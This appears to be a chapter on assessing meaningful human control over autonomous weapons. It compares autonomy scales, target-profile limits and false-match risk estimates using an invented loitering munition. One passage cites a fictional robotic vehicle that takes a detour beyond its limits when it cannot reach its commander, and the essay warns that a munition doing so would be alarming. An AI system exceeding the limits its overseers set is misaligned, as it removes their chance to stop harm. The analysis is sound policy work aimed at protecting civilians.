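Some researchers would prefer to ask about "meaningful human command". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) covers systems that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that people stop paying attention. It proposes that commanders write an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would authorise a set of future actions after consulting experts and rehearsing with the system in simulations that run at a speed people can follow.

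Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, use the phrase differently. They build on mission command, a military philosophy in which a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would receive its mission in much the same way.

Their best reason is that an enemy can jam communications, so a weapon that needs constant supervision may fail when its users need it most. A standard that demanded continuous intervention would also fit badly with how militaries work. They assign responsibility through command, and no one expects a general to direct every soldier's movements.

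The best reply is that mission command relies on things a machine lacks. Hepworth and colleagues concede that mutual trust, one of its central principles, does not apply to machines, and replace it with the commander's confidence in the machine within defined bounds. Their example shows why this might not be enough. A fictional robotic vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, under orders to notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7 per cent. The message doesn't get through, but the vehicle takes the detour anyway and the commander approves afterwards.

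The chapter treats this as disciplined initiative, which may well be right for an ambulance. A munition that exceeded its limits because it couldn't reach anyone would be much more alarming, since approval after the explosion couldn't undo the harm to the people it hit.

Devitt acknowledges a problem with her medical comparison. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter, partly because patients' conditions change quickly. She hopes machines will do better because people can restrict them to a few functions and they won't change their minds. That is a reasonable hope about the machine, but civilians and enemy forces will still move after the commander signs the directive.

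Part of the dispute is about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. The ICRC also counts limits that people set before launch as control, and by that definition much of what Hepworth and colleagues call command is a form of control. An assessor should record who had command, since this helps to identify who authorised the weapon and must answer for it. But command cannot replace control in the assessment, because a commander can have full authority over a munition that nobody can stop.

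### Software that proposes targets

A person can fire every shot and still depend on software to identify targets. This decision-support software generally falls outside definitions of autonomous weapons because people make the final decision. Conn and colleagues warn that its use might still lead to a significant increase in civilian deaths, and that rules about autonomous weapons could fail to cover it.

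Militaries want this software because they collect more information than people can examine. Ekelhof cited an estimate that one person would need 24 years to watch the drone footage from 2008 alone, and reported that analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of such data. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026) describes Israeli databases that use AI to track and update thousands of potential targets ahead of a conflict, and the American Maven system, which helps manage and even automate targeting. The paper adds that the human and procedural side of modern targeting has received far less attention.

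The software affects people's decisions by selecting and labelling what they see. Someone who approves a target marked "weapon" or "hostile" may have no practical way to check the label. Bode points to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and a bias towards acting rather than waiting. Faster decisions also leave less time to notice a mistake.

Suppose software suggests a valley for the invented munition to search and wrongly marks three houses there as empty. The commander approves the mission. The munition finds a real radar beside one of the houses, and the operator sees a radar where they expected one and doesn't intervene. The critical mistake happened before launch, so an assessment that started with the munition would miss it.

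Decision-support software can also increase human control. Ekelhof thought it might help people better understand the battlefield, and a commander who learns from the software that a house is occupied can avoid hitting the house. The software's effect on control depends largely on whether people can see the underlying evidence and have the time and authority to disagree.

The assessor has to limit which software to include, since even a weather forecast can influence an attack. A workable rule is to include software if an error in its output could change what the weapon hits or the estimate of who would be harmed, and nobody is likely to notice the error in time.

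### The munition's functions and who controls them

The table applies the five steps to the hypothetical munition, assuming that the data link works. The boundary of the assessment includes the unit, the manufacturer and the planning software.

| Phase | Function | Critical? | Who or what performs it | Who can change or stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Suggesting where to search and describing what is nearby | Shapes selection | Software and intelligence analysts | Analysts and commander, until launch |
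| Planning | Defining which radar signals count as a match | Shapes selection | Manufacturer's engineers and intelligence analysts | Commander can refuse to use the profile, until launch |
| Planning | Setting the search area and duration | Shapes selection | Commander | Commander, until launch |
| Launch | Authorising the mission | Yes | Commander | Commander, until launch |
| Search | Flying and navigating | No | Munition | Nobody |
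| Search | Matching a signal and choosing which radar to attack | Yes | Munition | Operator can only reject the choice, for 15 seconds |
| Attack | Checking the image for mistakes and civilians | Yes | Operator | Operator, for 15 seconds |
| Attack | Diving and detonating | Yes | Munition | Operator, for 15 seconds, then nobody |
| After launch | Responding to a lost link | Shapes the use of force | Munition, following a preset rule | Whoever sets the rule, until launch |

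People decide what kind of target the munition may attack, and one of them can reject the radar it selects. "Human-supervised" would be a fair description of this arrangement, but it would leave out the most important detail, which is that no person in the table chooses which radar to attack.

The commander's direct powers end at launch. If headquarters learns 40 minutes later that refugees have entered the valley, the commander can only tell the operator to reject whatever the munition proposes. This might work very well, but it depends on a radio or telephone line between them, so that line belongs inside the assessment boundary too.

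If the data link fails, the operator sees no image and cannot stop anything, so the assessor has to fill in the search and attack rows again for that condition, starting with what the munition does under the preset rule.

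## Choosing a scale of levels

Two tables as detailed as the one for the invented munition are hard to compare. A minister choosing between two weapons, or an ally asking what a partner will bring to a joint operation, usually wants a shorter summary. Engineers have offered numbered levels for this purpose since the 1970s. Most of these scales run from a person doing everything to a machine doing everything, but they rank different things, and some mostly measure how capable the machine is.

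### Sheridan's ten levels

The best-known scale comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles, and especially their mechanical arms and sensors. Thomas Sheridan's 1992 version of the scale has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
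3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

According to O'Reilly's *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. Critics later complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them, but Sheridan and Verplank never intended to provide any. The scale is good for describing how one person and one computer share one task. When the invented munition has a working data link and attacks a radar, it is at level 6, because the operator has 15 seconds to stop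 it. If it had to wait for the operator's approval, it would be at level 5.

For a weapon, the step from level 5 to level 6 is probably the most important on the scale. If the operator doesn't respond because they are confused, distracted or cut off, the attack goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. The step from level 8 to level 9 matters much less to anyone near the target, since at both levels the weapon strikes before anyone hears about it.

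The scale also mixes several subjects. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, noticed that levels 2 to 4 are about who makes a decision, while levels 5 to 9 are about how to carry it out. This makes some designs hard to place. If a person picks a target from a complete list, and the machine then chooses when to fire and informs the person afterwards, the choice of target is at level 2 and the firing is at level 7.

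Like the phrase "on the loop", level 6 doesn't specify how long a person has to stop an announced action (the veto window), so an assessor who reports this level should also report that time.

### Sharkey's five levels for weapons

Noel Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, and adapted this kind of scale for the states discussing autonomous weapons. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, he ranked human control over only the critical functions and judged whether each level was acceptable. Level 1 gives people the most control.

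| Level | Who selects the target and starts the attack | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person does both | Ideal, if the person understands the situation, has time to think and can abort |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a short time to veto | Unacceptable |
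| 5 | A program does both without a person | Unacceptable |

His reasons come mainly from psychology. People reason quickly and automatically about routine tasks, and more slowly and deliberately about difficult decisions. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. People then fall back on automatic reasoning and tend to ignore ambiguity, invent explanations, believe what they are told and overlook missing evidence. Someone who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may conclude that they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look like an enemy when the wolf threatening his goats is out of view.

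Sharkey rejected level 3 because it encourages automation bias, as one experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles suggested. He thought level 4 was worse because a short veto window leaves no time for doubt. He also objected that at level 4 the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes, which undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. He cited the US Patriot missile system as an example of what fast vetoes can lead to. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three aircrew.

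The argument against level 3 is not fully conclusive, because it depends on the conditions in which people work. Sharkey conceded that level 2 has a similar problem if the computer ranks its suggestions, since people may just accept the top one. An operator at level 3 with an hour to spare, a separate video feed and full authority to refuse might think much harder than an operator at level 2 who has ten seconds to choose among six targets. At the end of the guidelines, he listed what a commander or operator needs: awareness of the target area, the ability to notice and react to changes, active involvement, time to deliberate and a quick way to abort. An assessor can check for these at any level, and they seem to be better evidence of control than the level number.

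The objection to level 4 is stronger because it doesn't depend entirely on psychology. Even a perfectly rational operator might faint or lose the data link, and the attack would then go ahead. But rejecting level 4 for every use would rule out the supervised defences against missiles and rockets that many countries already have.

The guidelines reject level 5 only because it describes weapons that are autonomous in their critical functions. That reason will persuade only readers who already think such weapons are unacceptable.

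### Separate levels for each stage of a task

A single level for "selecting and attacking" can hide which parts of the task the machine influences. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into four kinds: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each to a different degree. For example, an X-ray scanner that highlights suspicious shapes automates much of the analysis but leaves the decision to open a bag to the guard.

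They proposed the model for deciding what to automate and how far. Their main criterion was the effect on human performance, followed by considerations such as reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. They also pointed out that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them, and can give them the new task of coordinating with the machine.

Proud and colleagues, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center, turned this idea into a more detailed scale. They were designing software to replan the flight of a future crewed spacecraft and kept disagreeing about how autonomous it should be. They named the four stages Observe, Orient, Decide and Act, after a model of decision-making by the American military strategist John Boyd, and wrote eight levels for each stage. At levels 1 and 2, the person does the main work. At levels 3 to 5, the computer works with the person.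 At levels 6 to 8, the computer works independently, and people have less and less access to information and less ability to override it.

With a working link, the invented munition might score as follows:

| Stage | What the munition does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Gathers and filters signals, then shows the operator selected information | 6 |
| Orient | Interprets the signals and reports a result only when one matches the target profile | 7 |
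| Decide | Chooses a radar and shows the choice without the reasons for it | 7 |
| Act | Allows a preset time to veto before attacking | 4 |

The profile 6, 7, 7, 4 is more informative than "level 6" on Sheridan's scale. It shows that the operator can stop the attack but depends on the munition for nearly all their information about the attack. A better camera feed and a display of the other radars in the area could lower the first three numbers without changing the veto window. If the link fails and the preset rule is to attack anyway, the profile becomes 8, 8, 8, 8.

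Assigning these levels takes some judgement. Another assessor might give the munition a 5 for Observe, because it filters the information it shows without clearly ranking it by priority. Proud and colleagues advised reading the whole column before picking a level, since each description makes sense mainly in comparison with the ones next to it.

The order of the levels is also open to question. In the Act column, a veto window of fixed length is level 4 and one that varies with the circumstances is level 5. A weapon that always allows one second for a veto therefore ranks as giving people more control than one that allows between five and ten minutes. This might rarely matter for a spacecraft, but it would be seriously misleading for a weapon.

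### Why levels should not be averaged

Four stages with eight levels each give 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 possible profiles. It is tempting to average the four numbers, but very different arrangements can have the same average:

| Observe, Orient, Decide, Act | Average | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 1, 1 | 4.5 | The computer shows the person neither its data nor its analysis. The person decides and acts alone. |
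| 4, 5, 4, 5 | 4.5 | The person sees all the data and can follow the analysis. The computer's ranking of the options takes priority, and it acts unless the person vetoes in time. |
| 1, 1, 8, 8 | 4.5 | The person gathers and analyses all the data. The computer decides and acts, and nobody can intervene. |

The person in the top row has complete authority but may have to decide without knowing the situation, while the person in the bottom row may understand the situation perfectly but be unable to prevent a disaster. Scoring both of these near-opposites as 4.5 would hide what an assessor needs to find out. Such overlaps are common because the four numbers must add up to a whole number from 4 to 32, which leaves only 29 possible averages for 4,096 profiles. Of those profiles, 344 average exactly 4.5.

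Levels are ranks, not quantities. Level 6 is more automated than level 3, but it isn't twice as automated, and the step from 3 to 4 may be much bigger or smaller than the step from 6 to 7.

Average levels are arbitrary because they depend on how finely the scale is divided. Suppose weapon A scores 5 for Decide and 5 for Act, while weapon B scores 2 and 7. Their averages are 5 and 4.5, so A appears more automated. If level 6 were split into three finer levels, the old level 7 would become level 9. Weapon B would then score 2 and 9, for an average of 5.5, and would appear more automated than A, even though neither the weapons nor the order of the levels had changed. Giving some stages more weight than others doesn't help, because it still treats the ranks as amounts.

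Proud and colleagues tried to keep the steps roughly equal in size across the four columns, but they relied on their own judgement and reported no measurements to support it. However, they warned that a 5 for Act does not involve the same costs or training as a 5 for Orient. They wrote a 35-question form to help designers choose a level, and acknowledged that until someone calibrated it, the results would mainly show that one function tended towards a higher level than another.

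Their method avoids the problem when it sets the level for each function. The form produces two limits, the highest level that people would trust and the highest level that would be worth its cost, and the designers use the lower one. This requires only that the levels be in the right order. But the team also suggested averaging several users' answers, which brings the problem back. Reporting the range of answers would be safer.

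### Scales that measure the machine

Some scales mostly rank what a machine can do. One is the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2007) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which grew out of workshops NIST began holding in 2003 on how to describe the autonomy of unmanned vehicles. More than 20 government organisations presented their needs at the first workshop. Hart, one of the NASA engineers, also contributed to the framework.

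ALFUS scores a system on three axes: how complex its missions are, how difficult its environment is, and how independent of people it can be. The working group used the example of a washing machine to explain why the first two are needed. It completes a cycle without human help, but nobody would call it highly autonomous. The score for each axis is a weighted average of detailed measures, such as the share of a mission that the machine plans and carries out itself. NIST noted that one could also average the three axes into a single index, but thought this would probably oversimplify. It also recognised that the steps between levels might not be equal.

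A high ALFUS score means that a machine is capable. A robot that finds its own way through a collapsed building to look for survivors would score very high, whether or not its handler could switch it off. The third axis is the closest to human control, but it measures how little help the machine needs, not how much control people have over it.

One scale could measure independence by the share of time that an operator spends interacting with the system. If the invented munition flies for an hour and attacks once, the 15-second veto window takes up about 0.4 per cent of the flight. This measure would rate the munition as almost completely independent, although those seconds may be the only chance to save someone living next to the radar. It would also rate a system as barely independent if an operator spent the whole hour steering a camera but had no say over the strike.

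ALFUS also may not cover such a weapon. The framework includes "unattended munitions" but excludes missiles and rockets, and a loitering munition shares features with both groups.

A high ALFUS score for ability isn't evidence that people have any control over a machine, but ALFUS is still useful to someone assessing control because it helps describe the conditions under which people have to exercise it. Its list of what makes an environment difficult includes radio interference, poor visibility, rough terrain and buildings. NIST also suggested that risk grows with the gap between the abilities a mission requires and those the machine has. If the invented munition often mistakes other transmitters for military radars in a crowded city, the operator will need more time and better information to catch these mistakes. A low score for ability can therefore be a reason to require more control.

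The following table compares the scales.

| Scale | What it ranks | Control or ability? | What it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank's levels | Who chooses, who authorises and who is informed | Control | Describing one function at one moment |
| Sharkey's five levels | Who selects the target and starts the attack | Control | Setting policy on the critical functions |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages | How much of each stage the machine performs | Division of work, which affects control | Deciding what to automate |
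| Proud and colleagues' eight-by-four scale | Who does each stage, what people see and whether they can override | Mostly control | Comparing designs stage by stage |
| NIST's ALFUS | Difficulty of the mission and setting, and how little help the machine needs | Mostly ability | Specifying and testing unmanned vehicles |

The eight-by-four scale is probably the best starting point for a detailed assessment of a weapon, as long as the assessor adds the length of the veto window and keeps the four numbers separate. Sharkey's levels are easier to explain to a minister, but they don't measure how well informed the operator is.

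### The case for dropping levels

The Defense Science Board, a US advisory panel, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Pentagon stop using levels of autonomy altogether. Its task force had reviewed many military-funded studies of levels and concluded that they were not particularly helpful for design.

Assigning a single level to a whole vehicle for a whole mission is misleading, because a vehicle does many things at once and can be at several levels at the same time, and because people and computers exchange roles during the mission. Levels also focus attention on the computer rather than on how well people and computers work together.

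Worse, in the panel's view, the military services had turned levels into development plans, treating each level as a milestone on the way to the next. The panel thought this produced brittle designs, which worked in the expected conditions but needed extra staff to cope with anything else. It also believed the services had wasted time and money arguing over definitions.

The Defense Science Board proposed examining each design in three ways instead. Designers would ask how to divide the thinking between computers and people at each rank, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, and how this division changes between the start, middle and end of a mission. They would also examine trade-offs. For example, a system that follows its plan very efficiently may be slow to detect that the plan no longer makes sense.

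These objections are convincing against giving a whole vehicle one level and against assuming that a higher level is better, but much less so against giving a level to one function in one phase. The Defense Science Board itself observed that Sheridan's levels were meant as a vocabulary for describing how people and machines interact at a given time during a mission. Using them that way avoids most of the criticism.

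The Pentagon had asked the panel to find ways to use autonomy more aggressively, and the panel complained that talk of levels reinforced commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It assured them that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level". That assurance may mean little, since people may supervise the Harpy, for example, only in the sense that they decide when to launch it.

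Defenders of levels can point out that without a scale, people often describe a system with a single word. Proud and colleagues called the word "autonomous" dangerous because people usually take it to mean that the computer is completely responsible. In their experience, cost and lack of trust usually limit real systems to partial autonomy, which levels give people a way to describe. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's book, Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez similarly argued that high autonomy is not necessarily desirable for many tasks and that the best solutions combine human and machine control.

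Levels are also useful to researchers. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment that varied the division of work between operator and computer, which would have been difficult without distinct levels.

The best argument for using levels in policy is that rules need thresholds. A treaty can prohibit attacks that no person has approved, but it would be hard to prohibit "poor collaboration between people and computers". Likewise, a coalition commander can ask an ally to guarantee that a person will approve every strike. The Defense Science Board's framework would help an engineer design a weapon that meets this requirement, but it provides no simple way to state the minimum human control that the commander wants.

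Two more recent proposals use lists instead of levels. Conn, Assaad and Tessier's 2025 template has a descriptive entry for each autonomous capability, and the 2026 draft from the CCW talks listed measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. Lists keep detail that a single level would lose, but someone still has to decide how much of each measure is enough.

### A strict default with agreed exceptions

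Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, tried to say how much human control is enough without requiring the same level for every weapon. They thought most earlier proposals were either too permissive or too strict. Under the Dutch government's approach, it was enough for commanders to exercise control while planning an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini considered this too permissive for weapons that search for targets, because conditions can change after launch. They considered it too strict to require the same tight control over every weapon, because this could ban rocket defences that hardly anyone considers unlawful.

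Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, started from three aims for human control: to prevent a malfunction from harming civilians, to make it possible to hold someone responsible, and to ensure that a person rather than a machine makes decisions about people's lives. They then proposed "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part gives the required level of control, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale. At their level 4, a supervisor can override the program's choices and abort the attack, but they removed Sharkey's reference to a short time for doing so.

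By default, every weapon would need level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions for specified weapons and uses:

- Level 3, where a person must approve each attack, could be enough if people had already chosen the target during planning. The operator would only have to confirm that nothing important had changed.
- Level 3 would also be the minimum for weapons that target people or crewed objects in places without civilians, such as some deserts and stretches of open sea. The person approving the attack could check whether anyone was wounded or surrendering.
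- Level 4 could be enough for defences such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down incoming rockets and shells.
- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making would all count in favour of returning to level 1 or 2, because they make a weapon harder to predict.
- Level 5, where the program attacks without further human involvement, would never be acceptable.

The invented munition would fail this test. It is an offensive weapon that loiters and looks for radars nobody has individually chosen, so the default applies. Its operator has only a veto, which is level 4. Requiring the operator's approval would bring it to level 3, which is still not enough. To reach level 2, it would have to report the radars it found and let the operator choose among them. If the unit instead restricted it to one radar that staff had already identified, level 3 might be enough, although the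 loitering would still count against it.

### Whether this brings intended use back in

These rules make a weapon's use part of the test without reviving the confusion between use and control, because the use determines only how much control people need, not how much they have. For a rocket defence, a veto is enough under the rules, on the view that the danger to people is smaller and there is too little time for anything else.

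The way the rules describe the use creates a greater risk. *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini's shorter version of the proposal, allowed level 4 for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions". It required at least level 3 for the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry on the edge of the demilitarised zone, because it targets people. But a sentry is a defensive weapon, so an army that relied on the word "defensive" alone could put the same robot at level 4.

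They later narrowed the exception to weapons that defend only against objects, which removes this contradiction. That wording could still be too loose, since a crewed aircraft is also an object. The Patriot is a defensive system, and it killed friendly aircrew in the Tornado and the F/A-18. It would be better to limit the exception to uncrewed objects and to ask how reliably the weapon can tell them from crewed ones.

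An exception is therefore legitimate only if it depends on facts that someone can check, such as what the weapon can fire at, where it is and who else is nearby, and not just on a description in a sales brochure. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested that states might have to tell one another which weapons they wanted to exempt from the default, and on what basis. This would give other governments something specific to challenge.

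Getting states to accept the default would be much harder. The United States told the CCW talks in 2018 that there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment". Amoroso and Tamburrini agree on that point, but they want states to approve the exceptions together, and the United States has opposed a binding treaty of this kind. Until states agreed on an exception for rocket defences, every country that relied on a supervised rocket defence would be breaking the rules. This would give those countries a strong reason to negotiate exceptions, but an equally strong reason to reject the default.

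An assessor can use the method without waiting for a treaty, by recording the level that a stated rule requires for a particular use next to the level that people actually have in the same conditions. For example, if an army uses a gun to shoot down rockets while a supervisor watches and can veto, the rules require level 4 and the gun provides it. If the army then moves the gun to a busy checkpoint and sets it to fire at people, the actual level is still 4, but the required level is now 1 or 2.

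## Recording the limits placed on targets, area and time

A level of control describes what people can do at a given stage of a task, but people also control a weapon by deciding in advance what it may do. Suppose two munitions each give an operator 15 seconds to veto an attack. One may search ten square kilometres of desert for six minutes, and the other may search a province for a day. A scale based only on the operator's veto would put them at the same level, but the commander of the first can foresee far more of what it might hit.

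Limits set in advance matter most when supervision fails. If the hypothetical munition loses its data link, these limits are the only control people still have over it.

### Three groups of measures

A joint report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) offers a practical way to organise these limits. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three groups of measures that can reduce or compensate for a user's uncertainty about what the weapon will strike, where and when:

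- Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where and for how long it may operate, and how much damage it can do. They also include fail-safes, such as a rule that it must destroy itself if it leaves its area.
- Limits on the environment keep the weapon away from civilians, or civilians away from the weapon.
- Measures for human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene. How well these work depends on the operators, so it takes tests with real people to find out.

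Boulanin and colleagues developed the framework from research and a two-day workshop where experts worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. They concluded that no single combination suits every case, but that most foreseeable uses need all three groups. Supervision might be unnecessary in a few cases where the weapon attacks only objects and the other limits reliably protect civilians. If an enemy can jam the link to the operator, the limits on the weapon must be stricter to compensate.

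This is expert judgement about what to check, without figures for how much each measure reduces the risk. The limits do have a clear purpose, which is that users should have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where they use it.

In the CCW draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS proposed a similar list of limits, covering the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It also said that the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention. This is worth checking for every limit, since a limit that the software can change does little to constrain the system. The list is not binding. At the Review Conference in November 2026, Russia refused even to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

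### Target profiles

The first limit is on what the weapon may attack, which depends on its target profile. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) defines a profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. At least some of these conditions are sensor readings that stand in for the target, such as weight for many landmines, sound for some torpedoes and the shape of a heat source for some anti-tank weapons.

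The sensor readings that trigger a weapon can also come from things its designers did not mean to target. An anti-personnel mine is meant for enemy soldiers, but its target profile may be "anything heavier than 10 kilograms", which includes children and goats. An anti-vehicle mine that takes 150 kilograms to trigger has a narrower profile, but a farmer's tractor still fits it.

A broad target profile weakens control even in a small area. For example, a commander might use a weapon that reacts to the heat of any vehicle engine and confine it to one square kilometre containing two armoured vehicles and 18 civilian cars. If the weapon attacks the first vehicle it finds, and is equally likely to find any of them first, it has a 90 per cent chance of attacking a civilian car. Halving the area would not lower that chance if the mix of vehicles stayed the same.

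Some kinds of target are much easier than others to define by what a sensor can detect. The ICRC contrasts a weapon triggered by the signature of a type of military submarine with one that targets utility trucks used by soldiers. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger the first, but civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape could trigger the second.

A weapon with a narrower target profile may miss real targets whose readings differ slightly from the expected pattern. A unit that keeps missing radars will be tempted to broaden the profile, so an assessor should record both missed targets and false matches, and note any change to the profile since the last tests.

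The record of the target limit needs the sensor pattern, a list of everything known to match it, and the rate of false matches per encounter. The list has to come from tests on ordinary objects as well as targets. Article 36 warns against testing an engine-heat sensor only on armoured vehicles and then telling a commander that it targets armoured vehicles. If engineers built the profile with machine learning, the objects that falsely match it may not look like the target to a person, so a list of imagined look-alikes will probably be incomplete.

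The number of trials also matters. If testers show a weapon 100 look-alikes and it produces no false matches, the true rate of false matches could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. They would need about 300 trials without an error to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 per cent.

Some designers hope to add profiles of things that a weapon must not attack, so that it would hold fire if it detected an ambulance, for example. Article 36 is wary of this because many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, their markings are not always visible, and commanders who trust the feature might use the weapon in riskier places. It accepts that a simpler version could be manageable, such as a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire. It suggests that commanders should not count on such features when they estimate civilian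 harm, and an assessor would be wise not to count on them either.

SIPRI (2023) reports disagreement over whether a whole class of targets, described by a profile, can legally count as the "specific military objective" that an attack must have. An assessor cannot resolve this, but should record whether the settings describe one known radar or any radar of a certain type, since a lawyer will need to know.

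### Area, time and number of attacks

The record should give the area where the weapon may search and strike, which can be much smaller than the area within its flying range. It should state the size in square kilometres and include a map and the navigation error. If the invented munition's search area is a square with sides of 10 kilometres, and its navigation can drift by 2 kilometres, the area it might reach grows from 100 to about 193 square kilometres. A larger area usually contains more things that could match the profile, and the commander is likely to know less about each of them.

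A record of duration needs both the age of the intelligence at launch and the longest time between the last human check and a possible strike. If analysts examined the area three hours before launch and the munition then searches for an hour without a link, it could strike on information that is four hours old. Recording only the one-hour search would leave out the three hours before launch.

The record needs a maximum number of attacks for each weapon and another for the whole authorisation, because a commander may launch several weapons at once. Repeated strikes give an imperfect target profile more chances to cause errors. In the ICRC's view, each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages something is a separate attack, which begins at activation. Someone who launches a weapon with ten warheads would therefore have to assess up to ten attacks before any of them happens.

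The Convention on Cluster Munitions sets a precedent for limiting the number of submunitions a weapon carries. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten from its ban if they also meet other conditions. The assessor should also record the radius within which each warhead can kill or cause damage, since this determines which people near a target could be harmed.

A limit is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces it. A timer that disables a munition's warhead after an hour builds the time limit into the weapon, but a limit that depends on the operator recalling the munition fails if the data link is lost. This concern dates back to at least 1907, when a treaty required certain naval mines to become harmless once their users lost control of them.

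### Whether civilians are present

Commanders can choose an area without civilians or try to keep civilians out. They may declare and enforce an exclusion zone at sea or in the air, and use fences, signs and spoken warnings on land. Boulanin and colleagues note that militaries already use such measures with sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and air defences. They suggest asking how predictable the environment is, how well users can observe it, how far they can control it, and how much an enemy can interfere.

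The record should state how many people are likely to be within reach of a strike, at what times, and what that estimate is based on. "No civilians present" is too vague, because it could mean that soldiers searched every building an hour ago or that someone saw only fields on a map. If the unit relies on a barrier, the assessor should also record who watches it. Article 36 points out that fences around minefields fall into disrepair and that the soldiers monitoring them may have to flee. It also worries that such measures shift the burden onto civilians to stay away. People who ignore a warning or never hear it remain civilians, and the commander must still consider them.

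The table shows what a record could look like. All the entries for the munition are invented.

| Limit | What to record | Unit | Invented munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Sensor pattern, known look-alikes and rate of false matches | List of objects; per cent per encounter, with the number of trials | Certain radar signals; 1% per look-alike in 300 trials |
| Area | Where it may strike, and its navigation error | Square kilometres, with a map | 100 km², with a drift of up to 2 km |
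| Duration | Longest time from the last human check to a strike, and age of intelligence at launch | Minutes | Up to 60 without a link, if the preset rule allows attacks; intelligence 180 minutes old |
| Number of attacks | Maximum per weapon and per authorisation, and the reach of each blast | Count; metres | One per munition, one munition authorised; 50 m |
| Presence of civilians | Likely number near possible targets, source of the estimate, and any barriers | People per site, with date and source | Map shows farmland; nobody has counted residents or closed the roads |

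The last row contains no number, which tells a reader more than a guess would.

### Estimating the chance of a false match

An analyst can combine some of these entries to estimate the risk of a false match. Suppose the search area has 0.2 radar look-alikes per square kilometre, such as weather radars or unusual transmitters. An area of 100 square kilometres then contains 20. If the munition has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking each one for a target, the chance of no false matches is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent.

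An area of 10 square kilometres would contain only two look-alikes, and the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. The smaller area gives the commander much better grounds for expecting the munition to attack only radars.

The calculation assumes that the look-alikes are evenly spread, that the munition encounters each one exactly once, that every encounter has the same 1 per cent risk, and that one mistake does not make another more likely. It also leaves out the operator's veto and the possibility that the munition finds a real radar first and uses its only warhead on it. Both would make a wrongful strike less likely than a false match.

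The other assumptions can fail in more troublesome ways:

- The look-alikes may be clustered. If 15 of the 20 are in one town, a 10-square-kilometre area that includes the town has a risk of about 14 per cent.
- The error rate may be higher in the field than in tests, perhaps because the enemy uses decoys. At 5 per cent per look-alike, the risk rises to about 64 per cent in the large area and 10 per cent in the small one.
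- The errors may be linked. Suppose all the look-alikes are the same model of transmitter, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this model fools the munition every time. The risk is then 1 per cent in both areas, so shrinking the area achieves nothing. But if the model does fool the munition, every mission that meets one will go wrong in the same way.
- The munition may pass over the same object repeatedly. If it can search 100 square kilometres in an hour, it could cover a 10-square-kilometre area ten times. With two look-alikes, that makes 20 encounters, and if the errors on each pass are independent, the risk is back to 18 per cent.

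The last case shows why area and duration should be reported together. A commander who cuts the area to a tenth but leaves the flight time at an hour may reduce the risk much less than the smaller area suggests. Cutting the flight to six minutes as well would bring the risk back down to 2 per cent. In practice, a transmitter that did not fool the munition on the first pass probably won't on the second, so the true risk for the longer flight is likely to be between 2 per cent and the figure given for the last case.

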